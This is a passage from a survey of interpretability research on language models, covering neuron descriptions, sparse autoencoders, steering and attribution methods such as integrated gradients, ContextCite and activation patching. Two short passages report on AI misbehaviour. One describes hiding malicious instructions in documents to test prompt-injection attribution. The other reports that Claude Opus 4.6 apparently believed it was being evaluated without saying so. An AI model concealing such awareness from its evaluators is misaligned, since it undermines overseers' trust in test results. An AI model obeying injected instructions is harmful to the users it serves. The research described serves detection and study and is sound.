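The third token alone contributes 40.8 of the 52, so a description can score well if the prediction for the strongest activation is accurate. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

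Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones, ran the rest of GPT-2, and measured how much the output changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the average activation).

A perfect description scores 1, and one that does no better than the neuron's average scores 0. This score takes far more computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

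Few neurons scored well. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. According to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, 1.7% scored above 0.7. The average was 0.151. Larger explainer models wrote better descriptions, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. Scores fell as the model being explained got larger.

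A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the second copy of GPT-4 applied it badly, or that no short description exists. Bills and colleagues got some evidence on the last possibility by looking for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit GPT-4's predictions better, and repeated. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. So the layer contains directions that a short description fits well. But they were selected only for being easy to describe, and GPT-2 may not use them.

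### Checking the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they collected sentences containing words that fitted its description, and other sentences containing words on which it fired.

On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, failed to fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions were still informative, since a combined measure of the two percentages fell from 0.56 to zero when Huang and colleagues paired the descriptions with random neurons.

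They explain how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 says it fires on "2000" and "2001". Bills and colleagues scored each description on five of the neuron's top excerpts and five random ones. The mistake affects the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

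Some descriptions are also too vague to check properly. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether mozzarella counts.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions could identify neurons that affect the output. For example, if a group of neurons represents the year, copying their activations from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They chose neurons for concepts such as numbers, verbs and places in three ways: by their description scores, by how well their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts, and at random.

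Except for numbers, choosing neurons by description worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing by activation worked much better on every task, so influential neurons existed, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

Even the better method needed hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Lakretz and colleagues had found single neurons with large effects on grammar, but they did so by ablating every neuron in turn and writing sentences that depended on them.

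### Better descriptions, and several per neuron

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three main changes to the procedure. They highlighted the important tokens instead of listing a number beside every token, generated many descriptions of each neuron and kept the best, and trained smaller models to write descriptions and predict activations. Using smaller models kept the cost to about $21,000. Each neuron got two descriptions because these gated neurons can fire in a positive or negative direction.

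Generating many candidate descriptions helps because the first can be far off. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The best description, about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds to spelling, while several of the failed descriptions named a topic.

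On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored slightly higher than the expert's:

| Model that predicts the activations | Automatic descriptions | Expert's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Larger Llama without this training | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The expert tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the automatic method chose from 25, so the comparison doesn't show that the model describes neurons better. More importantly, the rows show that the same descriptions lost over a third of their score when another model made the predictions. The rise from 0.151 for GPT-2 to 0.61 for Llama therefore doesn't measure how much descriptions have improved, especially since the networks and texts also differed.

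Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 top excerpts and only five random ones, so the scores show little about how well the descriptions fit weaker activations. They found that these activations sometimes matter for the behaviour a user wants to understand. The descriptions also cover only what makes a neuron fire, not how it affects the output. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a Llama neuron whose description doesn't mention John, even though the neuron adds "John" to the output when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or who wrote the fourth Gospel.

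Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to handle neurons with several meanings in *NeuronScope*. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of a neuron and splits them into separate conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #". A clustering program groups similar conditions. GPT-4o then rewrites each group's description up to five times, using the score as feedback.

They tried this on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of several layers of three models. The average neuron had 2.2 to 5.5 meanings, depending on the model and layer. The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. Their main comparison was with the same system without the rewriting step, so it doesn't show how much splitting the meanings helped.

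The number of meanings is also doubtful. Choi and colleagues' method described one neuron as firing on the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla. *NeuronScope* gives it three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one idea rather than unrelated concepts like cats and cars.

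### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores its features in superposition, no description of a single neuron will be satisfactory. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find the features' directions instead. SAEs became the most common approach from 2023, though Cammarata argues that they are unnecessary because the network's own neurons are already readable.

An SAE is a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first. Its input x is a list of activations from one layer, either of the neurons or of the residual stream. It computes

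z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z is a list of feature activations, usually much longer than x, and x̂ is the attempted copy. Each feature has a direction, which is one column of W_dec, and the copy is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's activation. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write it, training makes the following quantity small:

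‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

As in the network with the cat neuron, the first term is the error of the copy and the second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ. No one specifies in advance which features the SAE should find, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means.

The smallest superposition example in *Toy Models of Superposition* shows how this can work. That network stored two features in one hidden value, h = x₁ − x₂. An SAE can separate them with

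z₁ = ReLU(h), z₂ = ReLU(−h), ĥ = z₁ − z₂.

| Features present | h | SAE features (z₁, z₂) | Copy of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| second only | −1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| both | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Each SAE feature has one meaning, whereas the hidden value had two. In the last row, the SAE reconstructs h perfectly but finds neither feature, because the original network had already lost the information.

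The penalty also makes the SAE's activations a little too small, which the table doesn't show. When only the first feature is present, the quantity to minimize is (1 − z₁)² + λz₁, which is smallest at z₁ = 1 − λ/2 rather than at 1. (This assumes that every feature's direction has length 1. Otherwise, tiny activations combined with long directions could avoid the penalty.) *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI, proposes a version that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero. It also notes that SAEs must be very large to capture everything a language model has learned, and that some of their features are "dead", meaning they never activate.

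### From 512 neurons to millions of features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of the SAEs had more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most of these were invisible in the activations of single neurons. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much more interpretable. The features also scored higher than the neurons when one language model described them and another predicted their activations from the descriptions, as in the work on GPT-2.

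This is good evidence that SAE features are easier to read than neurons, at least in a very small model. However, a list of active features shows roughly what the layer computed on an input and doesn't explain what any one neuron contributed.

The next year, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest SAE had 34 million features. Of the features they checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, so most weren't simply copies of single neurons.

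They mapped the features by placing those with similar directions near each other. Features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake were close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The map was incomplete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but they found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead.

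Templeton and colleagues also steered the model. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. Raising a feature for coding errors made Claude report an error in correct code, and setting the same feature to a negative value made it ignore a real bug.

These experiments show that the features can change what Claude writes, often in the way their labels suggest. But they are weaker evidence about what the features do at ordinary strength, because features would never reach ten times their normal maximum in use.

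### What the copy leaves out

An SAE's copy of a language model's activations is never exact. Researchers can measure what is missing by putting the copy back into the model in place of the original activations and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. According to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a model with one of the best SAEs in one layer usually predicts only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Researchers who build circuits from features often need SAEs in several layers, which can make the predictions even worse.

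Many papers used a measure that made the damage look small. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0, rises to 10.0 when we replace the layer's activations with zeros, and rises to 2.4 when we replace them with the SAE's reconstruction. By this measure, the SAE has "recovered" 95% of the difference, but an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 is a large drop in performance for a good language model.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's SAEs, largely agreed with Bushnaq, but added that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters and suggested also measuring how well people can explain the features. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that prediction error is hard to convert into training computation, and that SAEs could be useful anyway. That second point seems reasonable if the goal is to discover what a model represents, but it is less reassuring if the goal is to rule out that the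 model represents something, because the part the SAE misses could contain it.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a perfect copy of the model's activations wouldn't guarantee that an SAE had found the right features. Larger SAEs tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. One of Bricken and colleagues' smaller SAEs had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger one had three, including one that fired mainly on the digits. Neither set is wrong, but the list of features depends partly on how many the researcher asked for.

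Absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that begin with "s". We would expect it to fire on "short", but it may not, because a narrower feature for the word "short" fires instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it favors having fewer active features.

- If both features activate with a value of 1, the penalty is 2λ.
- If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same vector alone with a value of √2. The penalty is then about 1.41λ.

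The second solution is just as accurate and has a lower penalty. It leaves a feature that seems to mean "begins with s" but has exceptions that are hard to predict. A person who looked only at the examples on which the feature fires would never see these exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues prove a related limit. In an ordinary SAE, a feature's activating inputs all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represents a person's age along one direction, a single feature can fire for everyone over 12, but it can't fire only for teenagers. Two features can identify teenagers together if one fires above 12, the other fires below 20, and we count only the cases where both are active. But some concepts can't be separated by any such combination, so adding features isn't a complete solution, especially when a narrow concept has to be distinguished from the rest of a broader one.

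### Describing the features

An SAE with millions of features needs automatic descriptions even more than a layer of neurons does. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces an open-source system for writing them and five new ways to score them. But as with neurons, describing the texts that activate a feature leaves out the feature's effect on the model's output.

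In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured each feature's direct effect on word scores by multiplying its direction by the weights that turn the residual stream into those scores. They then tested whether the ten words it raised most belonged together. One feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". About a quarter of features passed this test in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the early layers, but over half did in the last.

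These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but an ablation test supports the distinction. Removing a feature that had passed typically changed the score of its top word by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar strength that had failed. The features that failed may affect attention or later neurons instead of promoting particular words.

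Other researchers try to skip the example texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe what a feature's direction means when that direction is added to the model's activations. On a broad sample of features with especially clear existing labels, the best version's descriptions agreed with the labels 56% of the time. Those labels came from texts that activate the features, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that the new description is wrong.

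*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) combines descriptions and autoencoders in one system. One model turns a whole activation vector into a paragraph of text, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that paragraph. Anthropic used the system to test Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the vector, so nothing directly requires the text to be true. The researchers checked their findings with other methods.

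### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should be good for detecting those concepts and steering the model with them. In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from the labels of existing SAE features, which should have given SAEs an advantage.

| Method | Detecting a concept (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (from 0 to 2) |
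|---|---|---|
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Difference between averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | – | 0.89 |

The second method takes the model's average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. This is one of the simplest ways to find a direction, and it beat the SAE features on both tests, but prompting the model worked best for steering.

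Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year. They trained classifiers on 113 tasks, using either SAE features or the model's original activations. They focused on difficult conditions where a list of clean concepts should help, such as few examples or many wrong labels. SAE features sometimes did better on individual tasks but gave no consistent advantage.

One of the two main replies from defenders of SAEs is that the tests chose the wrong features. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using labelled examples instead of the automatic descriptions, its detection score rose above 0.9. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that steering improved two- to threefold when they excluded features with little effect on the output. These results suggest that much of the failure came from the automatic descriptions rather than the features. But choosing features with labelled examples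 gives up one of the main advantages of SAEs, that they need no labels.

The second reply is that these were the wrong tests. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, not for detecting or steering with known ones. Someone who has labelled examples of a concept can compute its direction without an SAE. I think this reply is consistent with the negative results, but it leaves SAEs with a narrower purpose than many researchers had hoped for.

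People have continued to train SAEs despite the criticism. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists SAEs for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

### When a direction changes its meaning

SAEs and most steering methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, that more of the direction means more of the concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) reports evidence against the hypothesis from two experiments.

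In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a language model towards four different tasks, including writing in a negative tone. Which task the model performed depended only on how much of the vector he added. In another, he trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Adding both steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

Later layers make this possible because they are nonlinear. Even the two-word network, F = g − 2·ReLU(g + n − 1), behaves like this. With "not" absent, suppose we steer it by raising g, the input for "good":

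| Value of g | Neuron's activation | Score F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |

A small push makes the score more favourable, but a larger push in the same direction activates the neuron that normally responds to "not good", and the score becomes negative.

One could object that Hewitt went looking for strange vectors, and that directions from SAEs or from differences between averages are more natural. He replies that he sees no reason to call those directions more natural, and that vectors trained his way steer better. He invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. In *SAEVerbalizer*, for instance, adding several feature directions at once produced a description that combined their meanings, although that model was specially trained to describe directions.

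Hewitt's experiments show that testing a direction at one strength isn't enough to establish what it does at another, which is a problem for labels based on steering at ten times the normal maximum. The experiments don't show that typical SAE features change their meaning with scale.

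## Tracing a language model's answer to its prompt, 2019–2026

Researchers designed integrated gradients (IG) and most other attribution methods for classifiers, which give one output for each input. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Anyone explaining the answer therefore has to decide which output to explain and which tokens can receive credit for it.

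### Choosing what to explain

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". We can ask at least three questions about this translation:

| Question | Output to explain | Tokens that can receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir"? | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
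| Which part of the prompt led to "noir", given the words before it? | "noir" | The prompt |
| Which part of the prompt led to the translation? | The whole sentence | The prompt |

IG gives most of the credit to "Le chien est" for the first question and to "black" for the second. Both answers are correct, but they are easy to confuse. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarizing a document, and the scores for the invented token fall mostly on the summary so far. The document may still have mattered, because it may have shaped that earlier part of the summary.

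Nguyen measured the size of this effect by running integrated gradients on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit (by absolute value) and the question received 25%. Another 36% went to formatting markers, especially the one at the start of the text, which carries no content. When only the prompt could receive credit, about half of the five top-scoring prompt tokens changed.

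The ranking also depends on which number represents the output. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If a prompt word raises every logit equally, the logit of "noir" rises but its probability stays the same, so the word gets credit only when the logit is being explained. The rankings of the prompt tokens obtained by explaining the logit, the probability or the logarithm of the probability correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62.

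### Integrated gradients on text

Most points on integrated gradients' straight-line path don't match any word. Two variants, *Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023), use other paths and so get different scores.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as the one Nguyen tested, add another difficulty. Each of their MLP layers consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As the input moves along the line, the router can switch experts and make the output jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps. For example, if an output is 0 until x reaches 1/2 and 1 after that, the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so IG attributes none of the change to x.

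In Nguyen's model, the IG scores typically missed the actual change in output by 56% with 20 points on the line, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the router's choices fixed reduced the error to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. The rankings were still useful, because for 91% of the predicted tokens, deleting tokens in order of score did more damage than deleting them in random order.

IG also takes a lot of compute and memory for large models. Each point needs a backward pass, which keeps intermediate results from every layer in memory, and the amount grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt.

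### The dispute over attention weights

A transformer already computes attention weights, which look like attributions. When attention moves information to a token position, it gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the dispute over whether these weights explain the model's predictions. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that the weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that whether the weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation and how one tests it.

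An attention weight shows how strongly the model draws on a position, but not what information it takes from there or whether later layers use it. The weights can still be a helpful clue, but their usefulness varies from model to model.

### Removing sentences and fitting a simple model

ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, needs no gradients. It looks for the sentences that caused a model to write a statement, which may differ from the sentences that support it. If the model misread a sentence, for instance, that sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it. The method is close to LIME:

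1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the documents in the prompt, and record the probability p that the model now gives to its original statement. Repeat this at least 32 times.
2. Convert each p to log(p/(1 − p)), which, unlike a probability, can take any value.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.
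4. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

In one example, 32 runs were enough to estimate weights for 98 sentences. Ordinarily, so few measurements can't determine that many weights, but the penalty makes this possible because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

Random deletion also helps when information is redundant. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer, and log(p/(1 − p)) is 4 if either is present and −2 if neither is. Deleting one at a time changes nothing, so both would score zero. A linear model fitted to all four combinations, without the penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 3:

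| Sentences present | Actual value | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| both | 4 | 5.5 |
| either one | 4 | 2.5 |
| neither | −2 | −0.5 |

The scores now show that both sentences matter. But the predictions are wrong in every row, because a linear model can't represent the fact that one sentence is enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and question answering with two models. It matched or beat attention weights, gradients and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. One of the two tests measures how well the scores predict the effect of random deletions, which ContextCite's linear model is trained to predict. The second test, which deletes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, is fairer to the other methods.

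They also hid malicious instructions in the documents. When an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. The ranking would help someone investigate a suspicious answer, but it can't show by itself that an attack occurred, since some sentence always ranks first.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, keeping the total the same in every layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers had special rules for attention but left out the MLP layers. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP (2024) also covers the rest of the network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of AttnLRP that multiplies each input by a modified gradient.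 This form changes the gradient rules at nonlinear functions, attention and normalization (which rescales the residual stream).

Ordinary gradients are inadequate here because they can give an input a larger attribution than the function's output. Swish, the nonlinear function in many current models, turns an input of 1 into 0.73, but its gradient there is 0.93, so input times gradient gives 0.93. LRP instead passes the function's relevance back unchanged, which is equivalent to replacing the gradient with the ratio of output to input.

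Attention multiplies weights by vectors, and both depend on the prompt. For a product such as 3 × 2 = 6, input times gradient gives each factor a score of 6, or 12 in total. To make the scores add up to 6, a rule has to reduce them, for example by halving both.

AttnLRP needs only one backward pass, far fewer than IG. But like the original LRP, it can give different scores to networks with identical outputs. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers also lacked a way to credit tokens' positions.

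### Passing credit through the model's own text

Models often work through a problem in writing before they answer. If the final sentence relies on an earlier step, scoring only the prompt's direct effect misses what the prompt contributed through that step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with a method called CAGE.

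CAGE starts with scores from any attribution method, for the effect of every earlier sentence on each sentence the model wrote. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each written sentence add up to 1. It then passes credit back through the model's own sentences until all of it reaches the prompt. Suppose a prompt has two sentences and the model writes one step and then an answer:

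| Sentence to explain | Credit to prompt sentence 1 | Credit to prompt sentence 2 | Credit to the written step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written step | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The second prompt sentence has a larger direct effect on the answer (0.3) than the first (0.1). CAGE also divides the written step's 0.6 between the two sentences, 90% to the first and 10% to the second. The first sentence's total is therefore 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the first matters more.

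Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods and four models on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit. CAGE improved this figure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% at most. The three exceptions all involved IG, either alone or multiplied by attention, and the figure fell only slightly. The test assumes that the model used every relevant sentence about equally, which nobody had checked.

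They also replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how fast the probability of the original answer fell. It fell faster with CAGE in all 80 comparisons they report for arithmetic, long documents and lists of facts. The average improvements were 16% on arithmetic and 11% on the other two tasks. This test doesn't rely on assumptions about which sentences matter.

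CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which discards evidence against the answer. Walker and Ewetz say that passing negative scores through several steps makes the results unstable. They present the method as a simplified account of influence, not a description of the model's internal computation.

### Tests that disagree

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes two ways to test prompt attributions. Researchers remove the top-scoring tokens, as they did with pixels, or they remove all the other tokens, which should leave the original output about as likely as before. Two 2026 studies show how much the results depend on the details.

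*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a popular version of the faithfulness test, in which each token's score is its chance of staying in the prompt. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text, which makes it easier for the model to reproduce its original output. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores beat integrated gradients on the test, 0.132 to 0.089.

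Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 without changing their order. After this correction, IG beat random scores on average in both models when the test kept the top tokens, but no method was clearly best. When the test removed the top tokens, IG beat random scores in one model and tied with them in the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text, so they may be poor at finding the few most important words. Huang and Chan computed IG with only 16 points to save memory, so a more accurate calculation might have done better.

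Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared two ways of removing words when testing attribution scores. They kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other examples. They then measured what share of 50 random token sets of the same size preserved the prediction less well than the chosen tokens. In the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 92% of random sets with deletion but only 68% with replacement.

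They ran this test on attention weights and plain gradients in seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These are some of the results for attention:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

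In the first row, the same scores look excellent with one kind of removal and worse than chance with the other. Neither kind is the correct one, because deleting words leaves fragments that no one would write, and replacing them can add misleading evidence. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both and trusting a result only when they agree. Across English tasks, 18 of 56 deletion tests came out worse than random. Most of these involved gradients, which often gave high scores to words like "a".

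Basu and Chakraborty did not test integrated gradients (IG) on models of 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory. They describe its results on BERT as strong, but the tokens it picked did not beat random ones by a statistically significant margin on any example in five datasets. Most other methods did no better on most of the datasets.

Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a replacement word. Their score for a prompt token is

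log [ P(answer given the prompt) / P(answer given the prompt with that token unknown) ].

The second probability is an average over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This gives "missing" a clear meaning but requires averaging over the whole vocabulary for each token of the prompt.

### Training a model to recognize missing words

Another solution is to train the model to handle missing words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that attribution scores should predict the effect of changing the input, and that the change should be of a kind included in the model's training. Ordinary language models fail the second condition because they were never trained to treat a zero vector or a blank as missing information.

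Steerling-8B learned to generate text by filling in tokens hidden behind a special mask token, so its training included many inputs with missing words. The mask token's vector is the baseline for integrated gradients (IG). A user can also check a word's attribution score directly by masking the word and seeing how the output changes. The model scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

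This makes the baseline much less arbitrary, but it doesn't solve all of IG's problems. In training, a token is either masked or present, so the model never saw the points between the mask and the real word, although Madsen and colleagues describe the line between them as a path through states the model was trained on. Nguyen, who works at the same company, Guide Labs, found that the IG scores for one version of Steerling-8B still missed the change in output by 13% with 2,048 points. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues report all concern the model's built-in concepts, so they don't show how well its IG scores predict the effect of masking a word.

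*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to name the information they relied on, then compares what they name with the measured influence of each piece of information on the answer. A model can err by leaving out information that influenced the answer or by naming information that didn't. It scores 0.5 if it always names its sources, never names them, or guesses, so it can't score well just by citing everything.

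## Tracing an answer through neurons and features, 2023–2026

Scoring the words of a prompt shows which ones influenced an answer, but not what the model did with them. To trace the steps in between, researchers score the units inside the model in a similar way. Conductance and the search for knowledge neurons are earlier examples. Most work since 2023 starts from the more specific question of how the output would change if one activation had the value it takes on a different prompt.

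### Activation patching and a faster estimate

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains the idea with GPT-2 small and the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right answer is "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". The original prompt is the "clean" one and the altered prompt is the "corrupted" one. Activation patching has three steps:

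1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation with its clean value.
3. Measure how much this raises the logit of "Mary" relative to the logit of "John".

If copying a single activation restores the clean answer, that activation carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the position of the changed name restores the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the final position. The experiment can't show how the model predicts that the next word should be a name, because the next word should be a name in both prompts.

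Every patch needs its own run of the model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, the units that move information between positions, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient,

where the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The total cost is about that of four runs, so Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving.

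The estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient changes between the two values. The two-word network, F = g − 2·ReLU(g + n − 1), gives a simple example. The clean phrase is "not good", with a score of −1, and the corrupted phrase is "good", with a score of 1.

| Value copied from "not good" | Actual change in score | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's activation (0 to 1) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
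| The input for "not" (0 to 1) | −2 | 0 | −2 |

With "good" alone, the neuron is exactly at its firing threshold, where software normally treats the gradient as zero. Attribution patching therefore misses the effect of "not" completely. Integrated gradients (IG) detects it because the gradient is −2 everywhere between the two values.

Nanda found that attribution patching worked fairly well for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates and then checking them with real patches. These checks catch false positives but not the components that attribution patching misses. In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that cause many of these misses, and changed the method to address them.

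The estimate's accuracy also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.09 between estimated and actual effects in one robot-control model, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes 80% of the error in GPT-2 to four components. Errors this concentrated take fairly little compute to correct, because a few real patches can replace the worst estimates.

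### Integrated gradients between two prompts

Arora and colleagues compare several ways researchers have applied integrated gradients to internal units. The methods differ in what they vary along the path and in how they weight the gradients.

- In IG-activations, the unit's own activation moves from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. This is how Dai and colleagues scored knowledge neurons, except that their baseline was zero.
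- In IG-inputs, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), the input vectors move from one prompt to the other. The score is the unit's average gradient multiplied by the total change in its activation.
- Conductance also moves the inputs, but multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step.

IG-inputs and conductance agree if the activation changes at a steady rate. Suppose a neuron is off for the first half of the path, where its gradient is 0, and rises from 0 to 1 in the second half, where its gradient is −2. Conductance gives it −2, the change in output that passes through it. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient of −1 by the total change in activation of 1 and gives it −1. So IG-inputs attributions don't in general add up to the total change in output.

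The version from Hanna and colleagues is nevertheless popular for scoring the connections between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, had introduced this use of attribution patching. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses Hanna and colleagues' version because it approximates real patching more accurately than a single gradient does.

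### Testing a circuit

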